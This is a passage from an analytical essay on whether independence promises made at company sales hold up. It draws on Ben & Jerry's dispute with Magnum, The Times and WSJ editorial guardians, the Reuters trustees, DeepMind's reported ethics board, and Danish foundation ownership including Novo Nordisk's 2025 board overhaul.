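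In July 2026 the foundation announced that it would close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding. Magnum called this a "mischaracterization of events". Harvey (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* that the company said it was "firmly committed" to providing the money. In August Ben & Jerry's signalled that it would replace the foundation.

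Both accounts could be partly true. Magnum may well keep giving money to progressive groups through a new organisation, and Ben & Jerry's says it will fund "a granting entity" to do this. But the existing foundation will have lost its income, and the people running the new organisation will know why that happened.

### Magnum's case against the chair

In October 2025 Magnum's chief legal officer sent the independent directors seven allegations against Mittal. The directors' reply, Ben & Jerry's Independent Board's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2025), summarises them in its own unfriendly words. Magnum accused Mittal of:

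- letting foundation money go to the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit that pays her a salary;
- allowing grants to Palestinian rights groups without telling the other trustees about Unilever's objections;
- creating a toxic workplace;
- wasting resources, for example by opposing changes to ingredients;
- breaching confidentiality;
- objecting to an interview with the auditors;
- setting conditions before she would meet the person investigating her own complaint about Unilever executives.

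Magnum went further in counterclaims it filed in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum accused the chair of making racially abusive remarks about white women on the board, appointing friends over independent candidates, and channelling about $350,000 to the Oakland Institute, which she founded. Magnum wants the court to find that she breached her duties to both companies.

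The charge about the payments is the most serious because documents can prove or disprove it, and because it concerns a conflict of interest at a body that was meant to be free of them. The payments' small size relative to the $68 million that the foundation received is no defence. The directors reply that Unilever's representative on the board had reviewed the foundation's work for years without objecting, and that Greenfield had also given money to the institute. Neither point shows whether Mittal stepped aside when the foundation decided on those grants.

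The two sides also disagree about the audit. Magnum's legal chief presented the allegations as "findings". The foundation says the audit found no wrongdoing, that lawyers defending Unilever against the directors' lawsuit helped run it, and that Unilever won't release the report. A company would normally have reason to publish findings that damage its opponent, though it might also hold them back for use in court.

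Magnum also has a reasonable argument about advocacy. The company's charter describes its social mission as "progressive, nonpartisan", and Magnum and Unilever told the court that the statements they had blocked were partisan. Nelson Peltz, an investor who sat on Unilever's board and whose firm owns about 3.7% of Magnum, said the brand's job was "to sell ice cream, not to make political statements". Critics who thought the board had become one-sided about Israel could add that a duty to protect a social mission doesn't cover every cause the directors support.

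But political statements were part of the brand that Unilever bought. Ben & Jerry's sold a "Peace Pop" in 1988 to protest against military spending. In 2018, under Unilever, it launched a flavour called "Pecan Resist" against President Trump's policies. Mittal told ter Kulve that most of the world's governments wanted a ceasefire too. The ban on naming Trump that the directors describe is hard to explain as a defence of nonpartisanship if the brand had opposed his policies with Unilever's knowledge seven years earlier.

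Mittal denies wrongdoing. Her lawyer says Magnum is repeating allegations that Unilever executives had rejected as "extreme personal slander", and is attacking her for supporting Palestinian rights. In March 2026 she sued Unilever for defamation in a federal court in California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026), she says the company threatened that, unless she resigned, it would announce she was leaving over financial misconduct. The independent directors say Unilever offered her a prominent role at a well-funded nonprofit if she left and the board dropped its lawsuit. Unilever says it recalls proposing that she could oversee applications for money from a trust. Unilever and Magnum have asked the court to dismiss her case.

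If Mittal did abuse her position, the merger agreement gave the owner no good way to deal with it. Only the other independent directors could ask for her removal, and they unanimously rejected the allegations. If Magnum is right about how she chose directors, some of them may have owed her their seats. The agreement should have let someone independent of both the owner and these directors investigate a director and, if necessary, remove them.

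Magnum asked a court to rule on Mittal's conduct nine months after she left the board, but it could have done so before she left. The allegations against her also don't explain why Magnum needed a term limit that removed Henderson and Dodson, or a rule that let the board meet with no independent director present.

### What the courts have decided

The foundation won the right to join the directors' lawsuit in March 2026, as Marrow (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, reports. The important ruling came on 21 August, when Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) gives the main points:

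- The independent directors and the foundation have no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, including over the appointment and removal of directors.
- The directors can challenge the new eligibility rules.
- They can also sue on their own behalf over money that Unilever allegedly owes under the 2022 settlement: $2.5 million to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million for Palestinian almond farmers.
- Magnum takes Unilever's place as the main defendant.

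The directors had argued that the first point would make their powers meaningless. Ben & Jerry's was a party to the merger agreement, but the board was not. If the board cannot sue in the company's name, Unilever has to answer for a broken promise only if Unilever itself, or the chief executive it appoints and can dismiss, decides to sue.

That is a strong objection to the agreement, but a weaker one to the judge's reading of it. Castel relied on the agreement's "plain meaning", and its drafters had clearly considered who could sue. They named people who could enforce the promises about jobs, Vermont and board seats, but nobody who could enforce the social mission. They also required the consent of a majority of the independent directors before Ben & Jerry's could use or waive its rights against Unilever, but only for the short time between Unilever's purchase of the shares and the completion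 of the merger. If that rule had continued after the merger, the board might have controlled the company's claims in 2024.

The court decided that these plaintiffs could not bring most of their claims, so it has not determined whether blocking the Gaza and Trump statements broke the agreement's promises about the mission.

As of mid-September 2026, the court had also not decided whether Magnum could change the bylaws without the independent directors. It had ruled only that they may contest the result. If they win, some may regain their seats and the right to choose their successors. But unless a higher court reverses the August ruling, they still could not sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's when Magnum blocks a statement or dismisses a chief executive for cooperating with them.

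## Do promises of independence made at a sale hold?

Unilever accepted an independent board at Ben & Jerry's to reassure people who feared what a new owner would do. Buyers of newspapers and news agencies have made many similar promises, because journalists and readers worry that an owner will interfere with the news. Some of these promises are decades old, so we know what happened when the owners first wanted something the guardians were supposed to prevent.

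### The conditions on The Times

In January 1981 Rupert Murdoch, who already owned The Sun and the News of the World, agreed to buy The Times and The Sunday Times from the Thomson Organisation. The takeover would normally have gone to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, but Thomson said it would close the papers in March if it could not sell them. John Biffen, the trade secretary, approved the sale without an inquiry and attached eight conditions, which he read to the House of Commons (Hansard, *Times Newspapers*).

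The conditions relied mainly on six "independent national directors", who sat on the board of the papers' holding company:

- The company could not appoint or dismiss an editor unless a majority of them approved.
- A majority also had to consent before the company disposed of either paper.
- They settled disputes between the editors and the company.
- Nobody could join them without the approval of those already in office.

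The editors controlled their papers' political comment, and they controlled staff and all other content within an annual budget.

On paper, this was stronger protection than Ben & Jerry's ever had. *Media Policy*, a chapter from the later Leveson public inquiry into the press, explains that the company needed a minister's consent to change the rules on editorial independence. Anyone who knowingly took part in a breach of the conditions risked up to two years in prison.

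During the debate, two opposition politicians noticed a weakness in the national directors' role. John Smith pointed out that the directors had previously helped choose an editor, but would now only be able to reject Murdoch's choice. Jo Grimond was a trustee of The Guardian, where the trustees appointed the editor themselves. He said it could be hard to turn down "a respectable man" who was not the best one available.

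The rules on choosing new national directors were better. *Witness Statement*, which Bagnall, Eccles and the four other directors of 2011 gave to the Leveson Inquiry, explains that the directors nominated a candidate, whom the company's chairman could reject. But if the two sides could not agree on a name within four months, the directors' nominee joined automatically, so the chairman could delay an appointment but not prevent it. In practice, the directors discussed a list of names with him, and each side rejected some of the other's. That probably kept relations friendly, but it gave the chairman more influence than the rules required.

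### Harold Evans's year as editor

Harold Evans had edited The Sunday Times since 1967 and became editor of The Times soon after the sale. He had sat on the committee that obtained Murdoch's guarantees, and he said publicly that no editor could ask for wider ones. Thirty-one years later, at the Leveson Inquiry's *Afternoon Hearing on 17 May 2012* (2012), he described under oath what had followed.

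Evans said that Murdoch was a good owner for about six months, but then became angry that The Times would not support the government's economic policy. According to Evans, Murdoch called in Times journalists without telling him and told them what the paper should say, although the conditions allowed only the editor and people he authorised to instruct them. Evans also never received a budget. The managing director told him that Murdoch didn't like anybody to see the figures. This left Evans in a weak position, because his powers as editor depended on staying within the budget.

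The first formal test came early in 1982, when the company moved ownership of the two titles to its parent, News International. Evans said that only two of nine directors attended the meeting that approved the transfer. The national directors had not consented, and Biffen told the Commons that the validity of such a transfer "may well be open to doubt" (Hansard, 1982). The national directors repudiated the transfer, and Murdoch had to reverse it.

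In March Murdoch asked Evans to resign and offered the job to his deputy, Charles Douglas-Home. Evans held out for several days. He contacted some of the national directors and hoped to meet them all, according to *'Times' editor seeks directors meeting* (1982) in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. One director, Lord Robens, said, "We cannot move until somebody presses the button." On 15 March the company confirmed that Evans had resigned and asked the national directors to approve Douglas-Home. Time's *Evans is out in London* explained that Murdoch needed the directors' approval to sack Evans but not to accept his resignation.

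Two weeks later, in an exchange recorded in Hansard (1982), MPs called this constructive dismissal, meaning that an employer makes somebody's position so difficult that they have to resign. Biffen replied that nobody had broken the conditions. He said Evans did not have to resign and could have taken his case to the national directors, but "chose not to".

Biffen was probably right about the wording. But his answer left enforcement entirely to an editor whose owner wanted him gone and whose deputy had already accepted his job. The directors could settle disputes, and Robens knew about this one from the newspapers. They could have insisted on hearing from Evans before they considered a successor.

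The independent directors might still have sided with Murdoch. Evans is hardly a neutral witness, since by February 1982 he was privately calling Murdoch "evil incarnate". Ascherson, in *Cross Words*, quotes a history of The Times that blames Evans's expensive changes for confusion and divided loyalties among the staff. Douglas-Home and the managing editor had both offered to resign before Murdoch turned against Evans. An owner could reasonably want to replace an editor in those circumstances, but the conditions of the sale were supposed to leave that decision to the six independent directors.

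Later editors made the same choice as Evans. Andrew Neil, who edited The Sunday Times for 11 years, told the Select Committee on Communications (*Minutes of Evidence*, 2008) that he could have dug his heels in, but would soon have been "the walking wounded". The national directors could vote to keep an editor in the job, but they could not make the owner return his calls or pay for more reporters. An editor who expects to eventually lose the job has good reason to leave early and on friendly terms, even if readers would benefit from a fight.

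### The Times directors from 1982 to 2022

By 2011 no editor had ever used the right of appeal. Bagnall and fellow directors compared their role to a nuclear weapon, which deters without being used. They said that both papers had been able to report freely on phone hacking at the News of the World, which had the same owner. This is real evidence of independence, but the directors were judging their own usefulness, and the scandal was by then so public that silence would have embarrassed The Times. They also acknowledged the limits of their power, writing that it was "implausible" that an owner with strong views would propose an editor who disagreed with them, and that an owner could remove an editor "by means other than dismissal".

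James Harding's departure as editor of The Times in December 2012 followed the same pattern as Evans's. Harding made clear that he was leaving because he had been told that Murdoch wanted somebody else. This time the national directors used their veto over the replacement. According to Press Gazette, a trade publication, they had concerns about Murdoch's 1981 undertakings, which included keeping the two papers separate, and declined to approve permanent appointments. In January 2013 the company therefore named John Witherow "acting" editor of The Times and Martin Ivens "acting" editor of The Sunday Times.

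The directors approved both men some months later. In a statement published in InPublishing's *Times and Sunday Times Editors confirmed*, they said that they had first discussed the papers' finances at length with managers, obtained new written assurances that the titles would stay separate, and interviewed the two editors again. They also said they would commission independent audits of any plan that might affect the papers' separate characters, and that staff could report concerns to them. As with OpenAI's safety committee, refusing approval got managers to answer questions. But Witherow, Murdoch's choice as editor, still ran The Times throughout the dispute.

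The assurances lasted less than six years. In January 2019 News UK, as the company was now called, asked the government to let the two papers share journalists. The government agreed that July, after insisting on clearer rules for the national directors. DCMS, the department responsible for the media, said in its *Notice of Acceptance on the Proposed Undertakings* (2019) that the 1981 arrangements "lacked clarity and certainty over roles and responsibilities".

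About eighteen months later, News UK asked the government to release it from all the undertakings. DCMS's *Consultation on minded to decision by the Secretary of State* sets out the arguments that print sales were falling, that the pandemic had made this worse, and that no competitor had to keep its daily and Sunday papers separate. Both editors supported the request, and the national directors wrote that the undertakings were no longer relevant. News UK offered to put similar promises of independence into the editors' employment contracts.

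The financial case was strong for merging the newsrooms but weak for abolishing the national directors. The competition regulator found that the independence obligations, including the directors, accounted for only a small part of the papers' costs. Ofcom, the media regulator, thought that a full release would give the owner more opportunity to influence the papers, and that News UK's substitutes offered no "firm guarantee" of long-term free expression. On balance, it still thought the release was unlikely to harm the public interest, because readers had many other sources of news and the papers had commercial reasons to stay accurate.

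The government could have varied the undertakings again, but it released News UK from them in full on 10 February 2022. The UK government's *Notice of release from undertakings* (2022) says that nobody responded to the final consultation. The guardian that was supposed to speak for readers, who might have lost something, had already agreed.

The national directors may have agreed because they were honestly persuaded or because they had been captured, and no public evidence settles which. Either way, the company's replacement is weaker. Press Gazette's *Directors purge Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch legal undertakings end* reports that News UK proposed a committee of at least three people to monitor independence and mediate disputes, but a mediator cannot reject an editor. A promise in an editor's employment contract protects the editor, who can give it up in return for a good settlement.

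### The Wall Street Journal's committee

The Bancroft family had controlled Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, for a century when Murdoch's News Corp bought it in 2007. As a condition of the sale, the family required a committee to protect the paper's integrity, and the two companies agreed on its first five members. Its main power, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, was a veto over the hiring and firing of top editors. It also had a right of access that the Times directors lacked. A letter from two senators, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Boxer, Rockefeller Call for Answers from Dow Jones Editorial Oversight Committee*, cites the committee's charter as giving it access to all the company's "books, records, facilities, and personnel".

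The first test came within months, when Marcus Brauchli, the managing editor, resigned on 22 April 2008. The committee then published its own chronology, quoted by Talking Biz News, a business journalism site. Committee members had told the company that "learning of the Brauchli matter after the fact" met neither the letter nor the spirit of the agreement.

In its press release, also reproduced by Talking Biz News, the company says it announced the resignation after a meeting with Brauchli and the committee. Both statements can be true, because the committee seems to have heard before the public did but after Brauchli and the company had settled the matter. The company adds that Brauchli would stay on as an adviser to News Corp.

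Dean Starkman, a former Journal reporter, argued at the time that Brauchli's consent should have made no difference. Talking Biz News' *WSJ editorial oversight committee failed in first test* (2008) quotes him as saying that the committee's duties were "not to Brauchli, but to the newspaper", and to its readers. This seems right, because if an editor can waive the protection, a company can buy the waiver from him, and the people the protection was meant for receive nothing.

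The committee still had a veto over Brauchli's successor. It could have refused to consider anyone until News Corp explained what had happened, as the Times directors later did for several months. Instead, according to the marketing news service WARC, it reprimanded the two executives involved, Les Hinton and Robert Thomson, and called Thomson an "excellent choice" for the vacant job. He may have been one. Murdoch had also proposed him as editor of The Times in 2002, and the national directors there interviewed and approved him. But News Corp learned that it could bypass the committee and face only a public complaint.

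The committee showed little more curiosity in July 2011, when Hinton, by then chief executive of Dow Jones, resigned over phone hacking at the British newspapers he had once run. Insurance Journal's *Panel Says No Evidence of Wrongdoing at Dow Jones* (2011) reports that the committee announced the next day that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing at Dow Jones. The two senators welcomed its promise to make sure that nothing illegal had happened at the company, but were surprised that its statement seemed to rule out further investigation. There may have been nothing to find, but the committee was entitled to see every company record and could have taken more than a day before announcing its finding.

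### Reuters and the Thomson family

Reuters, the news agency, made its promise when it listed its shares in 1984. It set up the Reuters Founders Share Company to hold a single special share and to protect the Reuters Trust Principles. The first principle is that Reuters must never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction". The company's rules barred any shareholder from holding 15% or more. If somebody tried to take control anyway, the special share could outvote all the other shareholders combined.

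The directors of the Founders Share Company, known as trustees, have no role in choosing editors. Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees* explains that a nomination committee selects candidates for trustee and the trustees' board appoints them. The committee has included judges from the European Court of Human Rights, who have no stake in the business. The 14 to 18 trustees meet at least twice a year, receive reports on the company's activities and question senior managers. This arrangement is good enough for guarding against a takeover, which is rare, public and slow, but it would be poor at detecting daily interference in the news.

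In 2007 Thomson, controlled by the family whose company had sold The Times to Murdoch, agreed to buy Reuters. The merger would give Woodbridge, the family's holding company, about 53% of the combined business, more than three times the stake the rules allowed. The trustees could have stopped the merger, but they exempted Woodbridge from the limit after it promised to support the Trust Principles, and the merger went through in April 2008. Pehr Gyllenhammar, the trustees' chairman, argued that the future of Reuters came before the principles, which would mean nothing if the company was too weak to survive alone.

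This was arguably sensible flexibility. In return, the trustees got the principles extended from the old news agency to all of Thomson Reuters. The exemption is for one family, so the special share still protects the company if Woodbridge sells to somebody else. The family also had a good record. Evans testified that Roy Thomson, who owned The Times before Murdoch, carried a card on which he swore never to interfere with a newspaper's editorial policy, and read it aloud to people who complained.

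Reuters was profitable in 2007, so its sale to Thomson was not an emergency rescue. The first principle forbids control by any single interest, however well-meaning, and a family with a majority of the votes is a single interest. The trustees therefore gave up the ownership rule they existed to protect. They kept their protection against future buyers and gained a promise about the other principles, but that promise depends mostly on the Thomson family's goodwill, and the earlier promise on Roy Thomson's card did not bind the next owner of The Times.

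Since approving the owner, the trustees have had few reasons to oppose it. In 2009 they supported a plan to replace the group's two sets of shares with one, which ended its London listing. The chief executive told staff that the change would "in no way diminish" the company's adherence to the principles, according to The Baron's *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009). In 2013 they appointed Steven Turnbull, a takeover lawyer whom The Baron's *Trust Principles guardians add merger lawyer to board* (2013) describes as close to the 2008 merger. His knowledge of takeovers could be useful to a body whose main job is to stop one, though his appointment may look like capture.

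The trust has at least survived. According to Thomson Reuters (2026), the trustees' board chose its own new chairman, Stephen Toope, in January 2026, 42 years after the listing. The Times directors lasted 41 years after the paper was sold, and had much wider powers for most of that time.

### DeepMind's agreement with Google

Almost everything known about the promises Google made when it bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014 comes from press reports based on unnamed sources. Neither company has published the contract.

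According to 9to5Google's summary of an article in The Economist's magazine 1843, Google and DeepMind signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the purchase to prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. Under the agreement, an ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". The board's membership was not known, though all three of DeepMind's founders were rumoured to be on it.

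If this is accurate, it was one of the largest powers any company has promised to a guardian body, but it would have been very difficult to rely on. The members' names were not public, so outsiders could not tell whether Google had replaced them. The board's main power would take effect only when somebody decided that DeepMind had built such a system, and no published rule specifies who makes that decision. Unless the agreement gave rights to a third party, Google controlled both parties to it after the purchase, as Unilever did at Ben & Jerry's.

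The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had negotiated for years for an independent legal structure, possibly the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. According to Fudzilla (2021), which summarised the report, co-founder Demis Hassabis had told staff in April that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

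Google confirmed that Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, was on that board. DeepMind said that its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, would join. It is unclear whether this was the body promised in 2014. If it was, it had become a committee of the owner's managers. If not, there is no public sign that the original board ever made a decision.

Google may have had good reasons to refuse. It had supplied DeepMind's money and computing power for years, and few owners would give up control of a business they were still paying for. But the founders' best chance to demand independence was before they sold. Afterwards they needed Google's consent and had no veto of their own.

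### Consultation and consent

A company that has promised to consult the guardian must talk to it, but can then go ahead as planned. If the guardian has the power to block a decision, that decision has no legal effect until the guardian agrees. The difference is greatest when the guardian is slow, timid or badly informed, because a guardian that does nothing stops the company if its agreement is required, but lets the company proceed if it only has to be consulted.

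The Times directors won one dispute with Murdoch and lost another within a few weeks in 1982. The first was over his transfer of the titles, which was legally doubtful from the start because the directors had not consented. They lost the second, when he wanted Evans to go, because a resignation was valid without their consent and they waited for an appeal that never came. The same directors faced the same owner both times, so their characters can't explain the different outcomes.

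Few powers to block are complete, because an owner can often get the same result by a route that needs no consent.

| Power | How an owner could get round it |
|---|---|
| Approving an editor's dismissal (The Times, Dow Jones) | Persuade the editor to resign |
| Approving a new editor (The Times, Dow Jones) | Propose only like-minded candidates, or appoint an "acting" editor |
| Protecting the editor's control within a budget (The Times) | Never provide the budget |
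| Approving the disposal of the titles (The Times) | Ask a minister to end the rule |
| Blocking a change of control (Reuters) | Persuade the trustees |
| Controlling artificial general intelligence (DeepMind, reportedly) | Unknown, because the contract is secret |

The Reuters trustees' power was the hardest to bypass because a takeover cannot happen without a visible transfer of shares. An owner can undermine an editor gradually, through budgets, private conversations and coldness, none of which requires anyone's formal approval. A guardian that protects a person therefore needs more than a veto over that person's dismissal.

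Better drafting could close some of these gaps. An editor's resignation could take effect only after the guardian had spoken to the editor alone. The editor could still leave, but the guardian would learn why before considering a successor. An acting appointment could expire after 60 days, with the guardian choosing the next acting editor. If the owner provided no budget, last year's could continue with an increase for inflation. The four-month rule for seating new national directors at The Times already worked this way.

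No wording can stop a guardian from agreeing too easily, as the Times directors seem to have done in 2021. The Reuters trustees at least made the buyer accept conditions in exchange for their consent.

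## Does owning the company protect a guardian?

The guardians at The Times and Ben & Jerry's each faced an owner whose aims differed from theirs. A guardian that holds a controlling stake has no such owner above it. Denmark has the longest experience with this arrangement. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* describes how foundations there control Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk. *Fonde får friere tøjler* (Eisenberg, 2026) puts the number of Danish foundations that run or own businesses at about 1,300. Britain's best-known example is the Scott Trust, which owns The Guardian.

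### How a Danish industrial foundation works

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls one or more companies. It begins when a founder gives it shares, and the founder can never take them back. According to *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023), the foundation has no owners or members, and its finances are entirely separate from the founder's. It may earn profits but can give them away only for charitable purposes.

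The founder also writes a charter, which typically requires the foundation to keep the company going and to spend any surplus on causes such as medical research. The foundation's board cannot change this charter without the consent of the state authority that supervises foundations. The founder and close relatives also need that authority's permission to make up a majority of the board. Under a national code, most of a foundation's directors should not also sit on the board of a company it controls, though a foundation may depart from the code if it explains why. OpenAI's Foundation would have to give such an explanation, because nine of its eleven directors sit on the company's board.

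Many of these companies have two classes of shares, and the foundation holds the class with more votes. It can then sell most of the company to outside investors and still win every shareholder vote. Investors cannot amend the foundation's rights, dilute its votes or merge the company into another unless the foundation agrees.

### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) is the most thorough study of how these companies behave. It followed 394 Danish companies with foundation owners from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others, excluding financial companies and very small ones.

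| | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
| Closed, or disappeared in a merger | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Share of assets financed by owners' money, not debt | 52% | 42% |
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Of those alive at age 30, share still alive at 60 | 70% | 20% |

Foundation-owned companies also had steadier ownership. After adjusting for size, industry and profitability, the standard deviation of the largest owner's stake over the decade was 3.5 percentage points lower than at other companies and 2.6 points lower than at family firms. The advantage over family firms was weaker on other measures, and foundation-owned companies were not significantly less likely to close or merge.

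Managers also left foundation-owned companies less often, which could mean either that the foundations were patient or that they were too close to the managers. But after a year of losses, departures rose more sharply at these companies than elsewhere. A foundation controlled by the company's managers would presumably have protected them. Among large companies, however, the difference was not statistically significant.

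The survival figures are impressive but hard to interpret. A founder usually sets up a foundation late in life, perhaps 30 years after starting the company, and gives it a business that has already succeeded. Companies that failed before then never became foundation-owned, so their failures lower only the other group's survival rate. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that the gap persists among companies that had reached age 30.

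That comparison is fairer, but founders may still choose foundations for their sturdiest companies. Suppose that 23% of 30-year-old companies are sturdy and fail at a rate of 1% a year, while the rest fail at 10% a year. Over the next 30 years, 74% of the sturdy companies would survive (0.99³⁰) but only 4% of the others (0.9³⁰), or about 20% overall. If founders gave foundations only sturdy companies, 74% of foundation-owned companies would survive, compared with 20% of companies in general. Those are almost exactly the study's figures, even though the foundations in this example contribute nothing to survival. Real foundations may well contribute a lot, but their contribution can't be measured from this data.

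Denmark's newest large foundation fits the pattern. *Coloplast-ejer giver kontrollerende magt til nystiftet fond* (Kristensen, 2026) reports that Niels Peter Louis-Hansen, the 78-year-old heir to the medical products company Coloplast, got approval in September 2026 to give his controlling stake to a new foundation, with the transfer due around 1 October. *Coloplast-ejer giver magt og formue til ny fond* (Vestergaard and Schmidt, 2026) reports that no charitable foundation of this size had appeared for decades. Coloplast was already successful enough to have made him very rich, so the foundation will deserve only part of the credit if the company is thriving in 2056.

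A company that was in disgrace when a foundation took it over would be more informative. Børsen's *Verdens værste virksomhed overgår til fondseje* (2026), an opinion piece by Steen Thomsen, discusses Purdue Pharma, the American drugmaker behind the opioid crisis, which is becoming Knoa Pharma and passing to foundation ownership. A single case will not settle the matter, but this foundation did not choose a company that was already doing well.

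Industrial foundations also helped pay for the research. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) added a missing acknowledgement of grants from nine of them, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers scientific freedom, and they report several results unfavorable to foundations. Still, the evidence on company-funded auditors and rating agencies is a reason to want the research replicated with funding from other sources.

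### Profits, and who else benefits

Studies in Denmark and Germany found that foundation-owned companies performed about as well as others, and a 2004 study found no difference in risk-adjusted share returns. Economists had good reasons to expect worse. A presentation from the Center for Corporate Governance at Copenhagen Business School lists several, including that nobody has a personal profit motive, no buyer can take over a badly run company, and managers may capture the foundation. If managers had captured most foundations and were running the companies for their own comfort, profits should have suffered.

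In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen compared 113 foundation-owned companies with one another, which avoids much of the problem of founders choosing foundations for their best companies. They measured "managerial distance", or how separate the foundation's leadership was from the company's. Companies with greater distance tended to perform better economically. Their explanation is that a separate board sees the company roughly as a profit-seeking outside owner would, because it looks at results and not at the difficulties of producing them.

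This supports keeping the two boards apart, but it should worry anyone who wants a foundation to protect absent parties, because distance from managers seems to have made foundations better at pursuing profit. A foundation can be entirely independent of the company's managers and still judge the company by its earnings, particularly if those earnings fund its grants.

Some evidence suggests that foundation ownership benefits other people. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, found that German foundation-owned companies employed more labour than similar companies. A study of 28 countries, described in IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, found that foundation-owned companies scored about eight percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. But these ratings depend heavily on companies' disclosures and policies,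 and founders who create foundations may already have run more responsible companies. None of this research examines what a foundation does when its company could make a lot of money by harming outsiders.

### Novo Nordisk's board in 2025

Novo Nordisk makes the obesity drug Wegovy. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company's capital but controls 77% of the votes. The foundation's purpose is to keep the Novo group financially and strategically stable and to support scientific research and humanitarian causes.

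In 2025 Novo's share price fell by more than 40% as Eli Lilly took market share. RTÉ reports that the foundation criticised the company's board for recognising changes in the American market too late and for being slow to change management. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had pressed the board over the summer to name a new chief executive sooner, and Mike Doustdar took over in August. In October the foundation and the board failed to agree on who should be on the board. The company's chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors said they would leave.

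Shareholders elected Sørensen as the company's chair on 14 November, and he remained chair of the foundation. The meeting record from Novo Nordisk (2025) shows that only one of the eight directors previously elected by shareholders, Kasim Kutay, stayed on the board. Kutay runs Novo Holdings, the company through which the foundation holds its shares. Four directors elected by employees also stayed. Some investors protested, but together they had only 23% of the votes.

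OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control when it dismissed Sam Altman, but it gave way in four days. Novo's foundation replaced almost the whole board and did not have to back down. One reason is that much of Novo's value lies in patents, factories and approved drugs, whereas OpenAI's employees could resign and join Microsoft. It also helped that the foundation wanted Novo to sell more drugs, a goal that investors had little reason to dislike even if they disliked its methods. The foundation also did not threaten the chief executive, whose appointment Sørensen had tried to speed up.

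The foundation plainly did not take orders from the people running Novo Nordisk in 2025. However, Sørensen had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up*, and Deccan Herald's list of candidates describes him as "not independent". He had been out of the job for nine years. A former chief executive knows where to look and is hard to mislead, but he may also find it difficult to question a strategy or culture he helped create.

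The co-option measure that Coles and colleagues used would be misleading at Novo. By March 2026, seven of the eight directors elected by shareholders had joined after Doustdar became chief executive, so the board was 88% co-opted. On an ordinary board that would suggest a powerful chief executive, but the foundation was behind most of the change at Novo. Co-option is a warning sign only where the chief executive has some influence over the vacancies.

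The foundation showed that it could overrule a board, and it did so for commercial reasons. That is not capture, since the group's stability is one of the foundation's stated purposes and a company losing ground to a rival is less stable. But the case does not show whether the foundation would be equally forceful against Novo's commercial interests, for example by making it withdraw a profitable drug that was harming patients. The directors it removed were also a kind of safeguard, since they were supposed to protect minority investors, who own nearly three-quarters of the company and cannot outvote the foundation.

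### What followed in 2026

Novo Nordisk (2026) announced that shareholders re-elected Sørensen in March 2026 and added three directors. The company said the foundation had left it to the new board to find two of the three. Poul Weihrauch joined as an observer, and the company intends to nominate him as a director in 2027. Sørensen had said he would stay for two or three years and prepare for a successor.

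The company shrank under its new leadership, reporting about 78,500 employees in November 2025 and 68,800 the following March, though the job cuts had started before the board changed. Its results then improved. In November 2026 it forecast that sales and operating profit for the year would change by between −2% and +2%, after previously warning of falls of up to 6%. Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026) reports that the shares rose 4.5%. Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum* reports that adjusted operating profit for the third quarter rose 27%. The new pill, developed under the old board, explains part of the improvement, so the recovery is only weak evidence that the foundation was right to intervene.

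Majken Schultz, who chairs another Danish foundation, the Carlsberg Foundation, said she would never do the same, and that the affair had confirmed her foundation's decision to go in the opposite direction. In *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* (Kongskov, 2026), she says that if the foundation has "red lines", the company must understand them. The same article quotes Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a finance professor, who thinks the affair could make international investors warier of listed companies with foundation owners.

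Sørensen's double role concentrates a lot of power in one person, but he gave up a third position. Novo Holdings (2025) announced that Lars Green, who joined Novo Nordisk in 1992 and later became one of its top executives, would replace him as its chair. Its new vice chair, Britt Meelby Jensen, also joined Novo Nordisk's board that November. The people who oversee the company therefore come largely from the same group as those who have run it.

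That group extends beyond Novo. The Lundbeck Foundation has a large stake in the drugmaker Lundbeck. In October 2026 Lundbeck announced that its next chair would be Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, Novo's chief executive until 2025 (Jæger, 2026, *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post*). A month later the foundation hired Karsten Munk Knudsen, Novo's outgoing finance chief, as its chief executive (B.T., 2026, *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*). Two men who ran Novo together will soon hold these posts, one chairing the company and the other running the foundation that oversees it. Both know the drug industry well, and Denmark has few people with their experience. But managers who expect to join a foundation one day, or to need the approval of someone who has, may be reluctant to make enemies, and a rule against sitting on two boards at once doesn't address this.

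### The Scott Trust and The Observer

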